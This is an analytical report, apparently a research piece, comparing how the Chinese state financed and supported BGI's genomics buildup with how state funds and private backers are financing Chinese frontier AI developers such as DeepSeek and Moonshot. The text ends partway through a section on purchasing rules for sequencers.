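# What China's State-Backed Genomics Buildup Suggests About How It Would Scale Frontier AI

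## What did China build in genomics, and why compare it with frontier AI?

Genomics is the study of genomes, the complete sets of DNA in organisms' cells. China came to the field late. In 1999 a few scientists in Beijing opened a laboratory to read one percent of the human genome for an international project. Two decades later BGI, the group that grew out of that laboratory, ran the national gene bank and built its own sequencers (the machines that read DNA), competing with the American firm that had once supplied them. State banks, ministries and city governments helped. Chinese companies are now attempting something larger in frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models, and several of the same state bodies fund or regulate them. China's longer record in genomics, which includes laboratory accidents and the gene-edited babies of 2018, may hold clues to how it would scale AI.

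### How sequencing works, and why it rewards size

DNA is a long chain of four chemical units, or bases (G, A, T and C), and sequencing determines their order. The human genome has about 3 billion bases, or about 6 billion counting both of the copies each person carries. Standard sequencing machines cannot read a genome from end to end. According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), laboratories break the DNA into small pieces, read each piece using chemical reactions, and use a computer to fit the resulting "reads", often billions of them, back together. A finished reference genome makes this easier.

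NHGRI estimates that the rough draft of the first human genome, produced over the 15 months to June 2000, cost about $300 million worldwide and that refining it cost about $150 million more. By 2006 a good draft of a human genome cost about $14 million, and in late 2015 it cost less than $1,500.

Most of that fall came from new methods and machines that any laboratory with enough money could buy, not from size. Size does lower the cost per genome, though, because a sequencing centre has to pay for instruments, computers and a building whether or not samples arrive, and a centre that keeps its machines full spreads those costs over more genomes. The machines also suit bulk work. Illumina (2010), the California company that made the best-selling sequencers, launched its HiSeq 2000 with a yield of 200 billion bases per run. Reading a 3-billion-base genome thirty times over, to catch errors,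 takes 90 billion, so one run covered two people, and a laboratory with 128 such machines could in principle sequence 256 people's genomes at once.

However, the trade publication Front Line Genomics noted, when discussing the $80 genome, that labour, data management and analysis do not necessarily get cheaper along with sequencing.

Pooling also makes the data more valuable, most obviously for rare diseases. A condition that affects one person in a million has about 1,400 patients in China and about 70 in Britain, where researchers may have too few scattered patients to identify the gene responsible. The Oxford epidemiologist Zhengming Chen makes this argument for China's advantage in Ye's *Unleashing the power of big data to guide precision medicine in China*. A large population helps only if someone collects the samples and lets researchers use them together.

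### From one percent of a genome to a stock-market listing

BGI (originally the Beijing Genomics Institute) opened on 9 September 1999. Its founders, Wang Jian, Yang Huanming, Yu Jun and Liu Siqi, wanted China to join the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read the first human genome, but they had no secure funding. When Yang asked for a share of the work at the project's strategy meeting that month, he "had to lie to the group about their readiness", according to the BGI history kept by Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, an American research institute. The money came within months, some of it from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the state's main research organisation. China's share was about 30 million bases on the short arm of chromosome 3, which BGI says required 500,000 successful sequencing reactions in six months.

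Accounts differ on whether BGI began as a state project. A May 2024 report by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University describes it as having evolved from an institute of the academy. *BIG to CNCB* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2024) calls the BGI of 1999 a privately funded non-profit that shared premises with the academy's own genome centre. The Wire China, a magazine on Chinese business, reported in 2021 that BGI was founded in spite of the government, whose officials did not yet take genetics seriously. The private version looks better supported. Yang Huanming co-wrote the 2024 account and might prefer that version, but so did three other directors of the academy's genomics institute, who had little reason to understate the academy's role. If they are right, the state adopted a genomics champion that had already shown results.

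Within four years, BGI had raised $10 million from businessmen in Wenzhou and the Hangzhou city government, and through its new tie to the academy, according to Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. By 2000, its sequencing capacity had passed that of France and Germany.

In 2007 BGI left the academy and moved to a former shoe factory in Shenzhen. The Wire China reported "an ugly split" over the academy's bureaucracy, while Yang and colleagues say BGI sought more support from local government. These explanations can both be true. The academy kept a separate body with a similar name, the Beijing Institute of Genomics, which now runs the national archive of genomic data.

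In January 2010, Illumina (2010) announced that BGI had bought 128 HiSeq 2000 machines, then the largest single order for the new generation of sequencers. The purchase made BGI famous. Most of the machines were for a new centre in Hong Kong, and BGI paid for them with part of a credit from China Development Bank.

A year later, in 2011, the state gave BGI a public function. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning ministry, approved a national gene bank, which BGI built. According to CSET, the finance, industry and health ministries also approved it. The bank began trial operation in June 2016 with 10 million biological samples, according to Beijing Review's *National Gene Bank Begins Trial Operation* (2016), and opened officially that September. Genome 10K (2016), an international genome-sequencing project, put the site at more than 47,500 square metres.

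In the same year, China started a programme for precision medicine, which fits treatment to the individual patient, often using genetic data. *Genetic predictions fail to pass the test* (Shan, 2016) reported government funding of 60 billion yuan ($9.2 billion) by 2030. According to Ye, the science ministry invested much less between 2016 and 2018, about 1.3 billion yuan across more than 100 projects. The two figures cover different periods and perhaps different funders, so the gap doesn't by itself show a shortfall, but it is a good reason to check what the headline figure for any Chinese programme includes.

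MGI, the BGI affiliate that makes sequencers, began trading in Shanghai on 9 September 2022. It raised 3.6 billion yuan, according to *MGI raise $518M in Shanghai IPO, shares jump 14.71% on debut* (Yu, 2022). BGI Genomics, the service company, was already listed in Shenzhen. By then "BGI" referred to a large group of organizations. CSET traced 445 companies, institutes, branches and banks with some relation to it, and found that Wang Jian chaired both listed firms. The Harvard geneticist George Church, a longtime BGI adviser, told The Wire China that BGI was a "merger of company, academic institution and government that blurs all the lines". CSET also names Novogene, Berry Genomics and half a dozen other Chinese firms outside the group that sell sequencing or genetic tests.

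### The state bodies

Many of the government bodies behind China's genomics buildup are also involved in AI. The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) funds research programmes. It ran the precision medicine projects and, with the finance ministry, founded the National Genomics Data Center in 2019. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees manufacturers. It had a part in the gene bank and co-wrote the 2021 purchasing guidance that favours Chinese instruments, including MGI's. China Development Bank is a policy bank, a state bank that lends to carry out government policy. The internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), had little to do with BGI's rise but matters a great deal for AI, because it writes and enforces the rules for chatbots and other public online services. City governments are also important, as Hangzhou and Shenzhen show.

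### Frontier AI and its Chinese developers

A frontier model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters, which developers set by training. The model repeatedly guesses the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing, and after each round a procedure adjusts the parameters to make its next guesses slightly better. Developers then train it further on tasks such as coding. The whole process occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Models trained with more computing and more data have so far tended to be better, consistently enough for companies to plan budgets around the pattern.

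Frontier AI's costs resemble those of a sequencing centre, since a training run costs the same whether ten people use the model or a hundred million do. But while a bigger sequencing centre produces the same genome for less money, a bigger training run produces a better model, and customers may not want the second-best one. Running a model also costs more than it appears to, because every answer takes up chips, and a model that works on a task for hours takes up a lot of them.

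In June, Chang (2026) reported in *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown* that lower costs and eager investors were helping Chinese developers move towards trillion-parameter models despite US restrictions. A month later, according to the investor Tunguz, Moonshot released Kimi K3 with 2.8 trillion parameters and Alibaba previewed Qwen 3.8 with 2.4 trillion.

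Five companies matter most here, and their origins vary. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund and became famous in early 2025, when its success wiped about $1 trillion off US technology stocks. Moonshot is the start-up behind the Kimi models. Alibaba is best known for online shopping. Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai, came out of Tsinghua University. ByteDance owns TikTok and makes a leading video generator, Seedance. None of them began as a government laboratory, although Zhipu comes fairly close because Tsinghua is a public university. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) adds Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, Xiaomi and others, and contrasts this large group with the United States, where the frontier is largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese AI therefore has about a dozen leading companies rather than a single counterpart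 to BGI.

The best public models in late 2026 are American, and estimates of how far China trails depend on the measure. Epoch AI, a research group that merges many tests into one capability index, found that the best open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download) had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. This gap only approximates China's lag, because Chinese firms release much, but not all, of their strongest work as open-weight models. The lag looks longer on private tests, which developers cannot see in advance. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 standard tests and found open ones 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* puts the historical range at 6 to 18 months.

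*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, is more optimistic and puts the performance gap in October at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. But a percentage gap in scores does not translate into time, and a few points near the top of a test can take months to gain. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, expected the gap to widen instead, to a lag of up to nine months, as Washington tightened controls on chip exports and on distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers. A lag of four to ten months seems a fair reading of the evidence, with more weight on the upper half because the private tests are harder to prepare for.

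### Why these two industries, and how to compare them

CSET divides the sequencing business into firms that make instruments, firms that use them to sell sequencing, and the hospitals, drug companies and government bodies that use the results. AI has much the same layers: chips, models and the people who apply the models. China entered both businesses at the middle layer. BGI became one of the world's largest sequencing centres using American machines, and Chinese AI companies became serious competitors using largely American-designed chips. Gul calls training without any Nvidia hardware the most impressive thing about LongCat 2.0, a model from the food-delivery company Meituan, which suggests that such training is still unusual.

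Two earlier comparisons liken BGI to Huawei, the telecoms company, rather than to an AI company. CSET argues that Beijing used the same tools to support both: research subsidies, process reforms, export financing, diplomatic support and purchasing rules that guaranteed a home market. In 2021, a US federal panel led by Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, had already called BGI "the biotechnology equivalent of Huawei". Both comparisons come from people arguing for an American response.

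Mei Yonghong, a BGI executive who used to work at China's Ministry of Science and Technology, said in a 2024 speech that CSET's line about Huawei was the only justification for American pressure on his company. In the same speech, translated in The East is Read's *BGI's Mei Yonghong on China's past, present, & future*, he placed his hopes for Chinese innovation in private firms and blamed the government for doing things it could not do well. He then asked it to do more for the companies that the United States had blacklisted.

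Mei came closer to discussing AI in an October 2025 essay, which Jia translated in *Mei Yonghong on Scaling Discovery*. He calls for big platforms, big datasets and big teams, led by companies rather than universities, and for a national bet on AI combined with biotechnology. He holds up BGI as the model, with researchers aged about thirty, no star professors, and more data than anyone else. He is recommending his own employer's way of working, and for biology rather than general-purpose models. Still, this is the closest anyone in the industry comes to saying that the genomics method should carry over to AI.

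Searches found no study that makes the whole comparison, so this report assembles it from separate research on BGI's finances, Chinese science policy, laboratory safety, research ethics and AI. Each section covers one part of the genomics record and compares any pattern there with what Chinese AI companies and regulators had done by December 2026. A match is stronger evidence when the same ministry, type of fund or legal tool appears in both fields than when two outcomes merely look alike. MIIT's preference for MGI's sequencers, for example, is a precedent for AI chips only if buyers of computing power have received similar instructions.

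## Who paid for the buildup, and who is paying for AI?

After BGI raised its first $10 million, it received larger sums from a policy bank, state-seeded investment funds, state-owned firms that bought shares, and the stock market. Similar investors, including a few of the same institutions, bought stakes in the AI developers DeepSeek and Moonshot in 2026. Tracking payments helps because the amounts Chinese officials announce can be very different from what a laboratory receives.

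### The loan behind the 128 sequencers

In December 2009 China Development Bank agreed a credit line of 10 billion yuan with BGI, according to AidData's *China Development Bank provides a RMB 600 million loan to BGI-Shenzhen*. AidData is an American research group that tracks Chinese state finance abroad. The line's stated purpose was to fund research platforms for healthcare, agriculture, bio-energy and environmental protection. BGI could borrow up to that limit and would owe nothing until it did. In 2010 it drew 600 million yuan (about $89 million), or 6 percent of the line, to buy its 128 machines from Illumina.

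At AidData's price of $500,000 each, the machines account for only $64 million of this smaller figure. The remaining $25 million may have paid for chemicals and installation, or AidData's price may be too low.

BGI's documented borrowing from the 10 billion yuan credit line is 600 million yuan, so treating the whole line as money received overstates the documented sum almost seventeenfold. BGI probably borrowed more than 600 million yuan, because AidData's database covers overseas projects. It lists this loan under the United States, where the machines came from, but a loan to fit out a laboratory in Shenzhen would fall outside its scope. The 600 million yuan is therefore a minimum, and the bank presumably expected BGI to use more of the line.

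The loan was still nearly nine times what BGI had raised in its first four years, and it came seven years before BGI Genomics could sell shares to the public. BGI had to repay it, and the size of any subsidy depends on the interest rate, which AidData lists as unknown.

### Sixty billion yuan for precision medicine

proto.life's *China Doubles Down on the Double Helix* set the 60 billion yuan planned for precision medicine by 2030 beside the $215 million with which the United States had launched a similar effort a year earlier. The contrast is less dramatic than it looks, because the American figure was an opening sum and the Chinese one covered about fifteen years.

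The best evidence of actual spending is still Ye's figure of about 1.3 billion yuan from the science ministry over the first three years. That is a little over 400 million yuan a year, roughly a tenth of the 4 billion a year that the headline 60 billion would have meant if spread evenly. Either the planners expected provinces, hospitals and companies to supply most of the money, or the programme fell far behind its planned spending. We can't tell which from one ministry's figure.

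Other public money was going into sequencing at the time. In 2016 the state-owned Yang Zi Investment Group built a centre in Nanjing that could sequence 400,000 to 500,000 people a year, according to proto.life. Illumina estimated that this was about as many people as had ever been sequenced worldwide. A project like this would not appear in the science ministry's accounts, and it is unclear whether anyone counted it towards the 60 billion.

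The announcement of a national priority also drew in private investors, partly because real estate was faltering, and their money arrived faster than customers did. At least ten Chinese companies soon owned Illumina's latest machines. One of them, CloudHealth Genomics in Shanghai, charged 29,800 yuan to sequence and analyze a genome, more than four times the average monthly salary in Beijing. Its chairwoman was trying to sell the service to former clients of her property business.

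### How a guidance fund works

Government guidance funds buy shares instead of lending. According to CSET, a ministry, province or city acts as the anchor investor, typically putting up 20 to 30 percent of the fund's capital. It then creates a manager or hires an existing one, which may be an ordinary venture capital firm. The manager raises the rest from what officials call "social capital" and buys stakes in companies in industries the government favours. The fund is supposed to make a profit as well as serve policy, and it can wait longer for that profit than most private investors would.

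Suppose a city contributes 2.5 billion yuan to a 10 billion yuan biotechnology fund, and the fund's manager raises the other 7.5 billion from "social capital." That term includes state-owned companies and financial institutions, many of which also belong to the state. The fund could therefore be almost entirely public money, even though on paper each public yuan attracted three from elsewhere.

Zero2IPO Research, a Chinese data firm that CSET cites, counted 2,107 guidance funds that had raised 6.51 trillion yuan by the end of 2022. If sponsors had put in the usual share, they would have contributed between 1.3 and 2 trillion yuan.

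A fund's size can mean the total its founders plan, the capital investors have paid in, or the amount the manager has invested in companies. The China Internet Investment Fund, which the internet regulator and the finance ministry set up in 2017, had a planned size of 100 billion yuan. By October 2026 its investors had paid in 30.1 billion, according to *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026), a tally by 战投观察, a WeChat account that follows investments.

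Funds of this kind hold shares in both of BGI's listed companies. Shenzhen Capital Group, a state-owned venture firm that also runs guidance funds for the city, is a shareholder in BGI Genomics, although CSET could not tell which pool of money it had invested. Another shareholder, SDIC Chuangyi, manages a fund for developing industry in poor areas. MGI's shareholders include a state-owned investment group in Wuhan whose job is to promote development in Hubei province.

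Three investors with ties to guidance funds left MGI's private shareholder base after mid-2023. CSET suggests that they may have expected more American scrutiny. A simpler explanation is that MGI had gone public the year before, and such funds make their money by selling after a listing.

### Who owns BGI and MGI?

CSET's 2024 report contains the most detailed public study of BGI's ownership. Its researchers took shareholders from BGI Genomics' annual reports for 2019 to 2022 and MGI's 2022 prospectus, and used two commercial databases, PitchBook and S&P Capital IQ, to identify who was behind each one. They classified the shareholders as state-linked, BGI-linked or other. They did not verify the companies' disclosures, and they do not claim that their list is complete.

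CSET concluded that state-linked and BGI-linked holders together owned 69 percent of MGI through its publicly traded shares, and 57 percent of BGI Genomics. Insiders held most of both stakes. CSET gives the stake of the chairman, Wang Jian, as 46.8 percent of MGI in one place and 52 percent in another. The lower figure leaves about 22 of the 69 points for the state and everyone else connected with BGI. At BGI Genomics, insiders and affiliates held 48 percent and state-linked holders 10 percent. State-linked investors also owned some of each company's remaining shares, which CSET calls privately held, but its summary counts those shareholders without adding up their stakes.

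Of the 29 public shareholders in the study with at least 0.05 percent of MGI, 22 had links to the state, or 76 percent by head count. Many of China's large brokerages, insurers and banks are state-linked, so an ordinary private company on the same exchange might also have a high share of state-linked shareholders. Without comparing MGI to such companies, it's hard to know how unusual it is.

One of CSET's examples shows how weak the link between a government and a company can be. Huatai Securities, a listed brokerage, has an affiliate that owns 1.6 percent of MGI, and bodies under the Jiangsu provincial government own 29.3 percent of Huatai. Multiplying the stakes gives Jiangsu an economic interest of about half of one percent in MGI. The province may have more say over Huatai than that figure suggests, but influence over a brokerage is far from control of a sequencer company. CSET accepts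 that owning shares does not necessarily bring control and treats the shareholder list as a guide to where the money came from.

Even on that narrower point, an investor's place on the list doesn't show that it funded the company, because an investor who buys existing shares on the stock exchange pays the previous owner. New share issues are better evidence. BGI Genomics raised about $310 million in a 2020 sale of new shares to selected investors, and CSET identifies five state-owned buyers, including China Merchants Securities and Huatai. MGI's 2022 listing raised 3.6 billion yuan. Each of these sums is several times the only documented borrowing from the 2009 credit line, and CSET found that neither company had generated much spare cash in the previous four years. Subsidies seem to have mattered less. CSET reports a little over $30 million around the time that BGI Genomics went public,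 counting only what the company disclosed.

The history that Yang Huanming co-wrote treats the early BGI as a private venture, and AidData also classes the company as privately owned.

Some of CSET's evidence for state backing fits that description fairly well. At the end of 2022, the controlling shareholders of BGI Genomics had pledged 51 percent of their shares, or 19 percent of the company, as collateral for loans. CSET compares the 19 percent with averages of 38 percent for private listed firms and 8 percent for state-owned ones, and places BGI between them. But those averages appear to be percentages of the controlling owner's holding. If so, the comparable figure is 51 percent, and BGI's controlling shareholders were borrowing against their shares more heavily than those of a typical private company. The research CSET quotes found that firms with government connections had less need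 to borrow this way because they could get cheaper funding elsewhere.

CSET reads Wang Jian's personal guarantee of 100 million yuan in 2019 as a sign of political connections, but it could equally be what a cautious lender asks of a private company's founder.

The state may influence BGI more through appointments than through shares. Mei Yonghong, a BGI executive, was a science ministry official and mayor of the city of Jining before he joined the company in 2015. Xu Xun, BGI's chief scientist, also directed the national gene bank's database and a provincial key laboratory. Overall, Wang Jian controls BGI, state investors hold sizeable minority stakes, and the company does a good deal of the state's work.

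### The national AI fund

The closest counterpart in AI to the 2009 credit line is the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, which the industry and finance ministries launched in January 2025 with 60 billion yuan. Almost all of the money comes from one investor, the third phase of the state's chip industry fund, known as the Big Fund. The AI fund therefore differs from the usual guidance fund, in which the state puts in a quarter of the money and finds partners for the rest, though officials and journalists often discuss them together. The AI fund has a 13-year term and may invest only in AI.

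On 19 October 2026, Wei Wei, who heads the industry ministry's science and technology department, announced that the fund had invested in a batch of projects but did not name the companies or give amounts (财新网 [Caixin], *工信部：600亿元国家AI基金投出一批项目 人工智能企业超6600家*, 2026). Three days later, 战投观察 estimated from company registrations and press reports that the fund had made about 16 investments in 21 months, totaling roughly 5.4 billion yuan, or 9 percent of its 60 billion yuan.

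The two largest clear figures in the tally are 1.4 billion yuan for Kling, the video generator of the short-video company Kuaishou, and about 980 million for DeepSeek. The fund also holds 8.95 percent of the security company Chaitin and smaller stakes in the language-model maker iFlytek and in Deep Robotics.

The WeChat account calls this the slowest of the state funds it examined, which may be unfair. After 21 months, about 13 percent of the fund's 13-year life had passed, and 9 percent is not far behind. The 5.4 billion is also likely incomplete. The fund led a Moonshot round of more than $3.5 billion, but the entry for that deal gives only the size of the round and not the fund's own contribution, which could be large.

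The same caution applies to the genomics figures. Only 6 percent of the credit line, about 2 percent of the precision medicine plan and 9 percent of the AI fund can be traced. These records show that the announced total is a poor guide to how much money has arrived after two or three years. They are too incomplete to prove that the Chinese state pays out a tenth of what it promises, since they cover, respectively, one loan, one ministry over three years, and the deals that outsiders could find.

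### DeepSeek and Moonshot

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who also founded the hedge fund High-Flyer, funded the company from his own wealth for three years. In April 2026, Anthropic previewed Mythos, a model that could find and exploit flaws in software. According to a report relayed in *China's AI funding surge mints a unicorn every 5 days* (Dina, 2026), this convinced Liang that matching Mythos would take far more data and computing power than he could afford alone.

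DeepSeek's first funding round closed in June at about 50 billion yuan, or $7.4 billion. Liang put in about 20 billion of his own money and became the largest investor, according to *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026). Early speculation had been that the Big Fund would lead the round. China Money Network's *DeepSeek Nears $12 Billion Funding Round Supported by Tencent and CATL* (2026) reports that Tencent contributed about 10 billion and the battery maker CATL about 5 billion. The online retailer JD.com, the games company NetEase and the national AI fund also took part.

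The company register shows that the fund held 0.28 percent of DeepSeek in July, while a partnership for the other outside investors held 8.52 percent, according to *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026), on the financial portal Eastmoney (东方财富网). The fund's 980 million yuan was about 2 percent of the round. A little more state money came in indirectly. *DeepSeek完成首轮融资 多家A股公司间接参股* (2026), from the Securities Times (证券时报), lists Bank of China, the Agricultural Bank of China and other lenders as indirect holders through the National Green Development Fund.

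The second round, in October, was about twice as large. DeepSeek had first aimed for 50 billion yuan, and The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* put the result at nearly $16 billion, with powerful state-backed institutions among the investors. In November the register named all 31 investors. *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026), a STAR Market Daily report, gives each investor's share of the new partnership and puts the investment by one of them, the venture firm Monolith, at 7.5 billion yuan. That implies a total of about 104.5 billion yuan, which can be used with the shares to estimate the other investors' contributions.

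| Investor in the second round | Share of the partnership | Approximate sum, yuan | State-linked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 9.6% | 10 billion | No |
| Three CATL-linked funds | 9.6% | 10 billion | No |
| China Mobile | 7.7% | 8 billion | Yes |
| CITIC Securities | 7.7% | 8 billion | Yes |
| Monolith | 7.2% | 7.5 billion | No |
| Fund linked to China Life | 4.8% | 5 billion | Yes |
| Fund linked to CPE, a private equity firm | 3.3% | 3.5 billion | Yes, by CSET's reckoning |
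| China Telecom | 2.9% | 3 billion | Yes |
| Two funds linked to CICC, an investment bank | 1.9% | 2 billion | Yes |
| Nineteen others, including Meituan, NetEase, vivo and Midea | about 45% | about 47.5 billion | Mostly not, at first sight |

By this count, state-linked investors supplied about 28 percent of the second round, compared with only a few percent of the first. If the whole increase in DeepSeek's registered capital went to the new partnership, the partnership owns about 17 percent of the company, and the state-linked investors together own just under 5 percent.

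Some of the names among DeepSeek's new investors also appear in genomics. CSET describes CPE as the private equity arm of CITIC Securities and lists it as MGI's second-largest shareholder. China Life, the state insurer, backs one of the funds that invested in BGI Genomics. CITIC and China Life invest in so much of Chinese industry that this overlap is weak evidence of a special genomics method. Seven of DeepSeek's 31 new investors, or 23 percent, have obvious links to the state, compared with 76 percent of MGI's larger public shareholders. CSET traced owners through more layers than the table does, so the true gap is probably narrower, but it is unlikely to disappear.

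DeepSeek also set the terms. 杨 reports that the company vetted investors, gave them little information and refused almost every request for better conditions. One investor courted by several fund managers failed the vetting. At least one state investor stayed out because its rules barred it from holding shares through this kind of structure. The first-round investors had already accepted a five-year lockup. Liang owns 99 percent of the company that manages the partnership, so these shares will not give state investors a say in what DeepSeek does.

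Moonshot's case is less lopsided. In July 2026 the register showed new shareholders that included a technology fund of the national social security system, according to 鞭牛士Bianews' *多只国资基金等入股月之暗面* (2026). For once a state body, the national AI fund, led the company's later round, and lead investors usually negotiate the price. Moonshot was already well known by then, as Jiang had reported a valuation of $30 billion in June.

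AI companies can also raise money on the stock market. Zhipu was worth about $95 billion in June 2026, and its rival MiniMax, which is listed in Hong Kong, was worth about $18 billion. DeepSeek has hired CITIC Securities, one of its new investors, to prepare a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market, the technology board where MGI listed in 2022.

### Does the state lead or follow?

The Chinese state has mostly backed companies after they had established themselves. BGI had proved itself in the Human Genome Project years before China Development Bank offered it a credit line. DeepSeek had been world-famous for more than a year before a state fund appeared on its shareholder list. *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen 2026) reports that Xi Jinping urged investors in July 2026 to "invest early, invest small". But the national AI fund had just bought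 a small stake in a company worth more than $50 billion.

State money seems to have mattered more to BGI than to DeepSeek. The 2010 loan covered the whole purchase that made BGI the world's largest sequencing centre, and a young institute would probably have struggled to borrow $89 million elsewhere. DeepSeek's first round would have gone ahead without the national AI fund. Its second might have been smaller without China Mobile and CITIC, but demand was about double the original target, so private investors could probably have filled much of the gap. Neither DeepSeek's nor Moonshot's reported rounds include anything like BGI's policy-bank credit.

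The best argument that the state leads in funding AI comes from the wider private-equity market. State-affiliated investors supplied more than 90 percent of the capital commitments tracked in China's private-equity market in 2025, up from just under 79 percent in 2021, according to figures from the data provider Zerone that Chen cites. Private companies could still pay for most of a DeepSeek round because Zerone measures what investors promise to funds, while Tencent and CATL can invest directly from their own balance sheets. The state's share also rose partly because private and foreign investors pulled back. The 90 percent figure is more relevant than the DeepSeek round to a start-up without a famous founder or a rich corporate backer, which may have to raise money from the state in some form.

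State funds have also invested earlier in hardware than in models. By 战投观察's count, the China Internet Investment Fund has stakes in 13 makers of AI chips and related hardware and 6 model developers. It backed the robot maker Unitree in 2022, four years before the company listed, which is closer to the patience Xi asked for. It also led a funding round for the speech company Unisound in 2018, seven years before that firm went public.

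Funding rounds also leave out one of the largest sources of money. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance can pay for data centres and model training with income from their much bigger businesses in advertising, games, shopping and cloud services. BGI never had a comparable source of income, so it had to borrow or sell shares to grow, and mostly state institutions could lend or buy on that scale. The leading AI developers have had richer private backers, so state investors have had to ask DeepSeek for a place in its funding round.

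## How did China get the machines it could not make?

BGI bought 128 sequencers from California on credit in 2010 because no Chinese company made anything comparable. Five years later, BGI was selling its own sequencer, and by 2022 its affiliate MGI was installing more new machines in China than Illumina was. BGI managed this largely by buying an American sequencer company, with the US government's approval. Chinese AI developers also began by buying American hardware, but the US government closed that route before any of them could own the technology behind it.

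### From customer to owner

The HiSeq 2000 was Illumina's newest model, and Illumina planned to install BGI's machines over the four quarters of 2010. BGI gained enormous capacity and, presumably, staff who could run sequencers on a scale few others had tried, but it did not learn how to build them. It also came to depend on Illumina, because each run uses up chemicals, called reagents, that usually come from the machine's maker.

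In 2012 BGI got the chance to buy a company with its own sequencing method. Complete Genomics, of Mountain View, California, sold its sequencing results as a service. It had lost $72.3 million in 2011 on revenue of $19.3 million, and in June 2012 it announced that it was considering a restructuring or other options. According to AidData's *China Eximbank contributes $75 million USD*, BGI agreed in September to pay $3.15 a share, or about $118 million, with help from Chinese state banks. That was about a third more than BGI had borrowed to buy Illumina's machines.

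Illumina then made a competing hostile bid. It argued that BGI was state-owned, which AidData says it was not, and that the sale would put personal genetic information in Chinese hands. BGI replied that American competition regulators would never let Illumina buy a rival because it was already dominant. Some US politicians worried that the technology could help China develop biological weapons.

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign takeovers for security risks, cleared the sale on 28 December 2012. Three Chinese agencies also had to approve it, and BGI extended its offer at least eleven times while it waited. The deal closed on 18 March 2013.

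The purchase gave BGI patents and a working alternative to Illumina's method. Sequencers read DNA by photographing flashes of light. For most of them, a single molecule's signal is too weak, so they first copy each fragment many times. Illumina's machines grow the copies in clusters on a glass surface. Complete Genomics instead copied each fragment into a tiny ball of DNA and packed the balls onto a grid. MGI's machines still work this way, and the "DNB" in DNBSEQ, their technology's name, stands for "DNA nanoball".

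According to AidData, BGI credited the takeover for the sequencers it released in 2015 and 2016. The shared method makes this claim easy to believe, although companies like to say their acquisitions paid off. The Chinese government had its own reasons to welcome the deal, since its five-year plans had set targets for sequencing patents and domestic production of the equipment.

### How far MGI has come

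MGI (2025) dates the first commercial launch of DNBSEQ to 2015. MGI (2019) reported 1,000 machines in 16 countries by January 2019, and the number had passed 3,900 by April 2025.

Market share is harder to determine because analysts measure it differently. CSET takes its Chinese figures from brokerage research and presents them as shares of revenue. Yicai Global's *China Goes Overseas 2.0* gives a matching series for Illumina but switches to newly installed machines in 2023. Yicai Global's *MGI Performance Meeting* (2024) reports both measures for the world market in 2023, using data MGI presented to investors.

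| Market and year | Measure | MGI | Illumina |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2020 | Share of market | 13% | 59% |
| China, 2022 | Share of market | 39% | 37% |
| China, 2023 | New machines installed | 47.3% | 26.5% |
| World, 2022 | Share of market | about 5% | not given |
| World, 2023 | Revenue | 6.7% | not given |
| World, 2023 | New machines installed | 18.7% | not given |

The table suggests that MGI has led new installations in China since 2022. It does not show that MGI's Chinese share rose from 39 to 47 percent in a year, because the two figures probably measure different things. Globally, MGI installed nearly a fifth of new sequencers in 2023 but took only about a fifteenth of the revenue. Reagents probably explain much of this gap, since Illumina has had many more machines in laboratories for much longer, and they all need supplies. MGI's revenue share should therefore rise after its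 share of installations does, provided that its customers keep their machines busy.

BGI began selling its own sequencer in 2015, five years after it ordered Illumina's machines and two years after it took over Complete Genomics. It led new installations in China by 2022, twelve years after the order and nine after the takeover. Outside China, MGI was still a distant challenger in 2023.

Growth was also expensive for MGI. Its spending on sales and administration rose from 21 percent of revenue in 2021 to 39 percent in the year to September 2023, according to CSET. Patent lawsuits held the company back in the United States. A December 2021 injunction barred BGI and its affiliates from advertising their sequencers there, until later rulings allowed Complete Genomics, by then MGI's subsidiary, to start selling.

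MGI's success covers only short-read sequencing, which Illumina's main machines also do. Short reads are cheap and accurate but hard to fit together where the genome repeats itself. Long-read machines can handle those stretches, and Wang and van der Kley report in *PRC Fears Dependence on US-led Core Biotech Tools* that Oxford Nanopore of Britain and Pacific Biosciences of the United States lead that field. They also found that Chinese laboratories still rely on American suppliers for the best enzymes and DNA-assembly kits, and that Chinese substitutes are not yet as good. But they credit MGI's DNBSEQ with sequencing a human genome for around $100 and with breaking Illumina's near-monopoly in many markets. China is strongest in the one area where it could buy a maker outright. That may be a coincidence, but it fits the view that the takeover mattered more than the general push for self-reliance.

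### Rules for buyers and a ban on Illumina

In 2021 the finance ministry and MIIT issued Order 551, government purchasing guidance that favours local products in 315 categories, 178 of them medical. MGI's sequencers and several of its other instruments qualified. Public hospitals and universities are likely buyers of such machines, so the guidance reaches a large part of the market. MGI described "domestic substitution", the replacement of imported technology with Chinese products, as an opportunity.

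MGI's share tripled between 2020 and 2022, and CSET attributes the growth at least partly to government support of this kind. The timing fits, but it doesn't show how much of the growth came from the guidance and how much from MGI's lower costs and heavier selling. In 2021, MGI earned 54 percent of its revenue outside China, where Order 551 had no force. That figure covers all its products, not only sequencers, but it suggests MGI could win customers who were free to choose. The guidance probably sped up a shift that had already begun.

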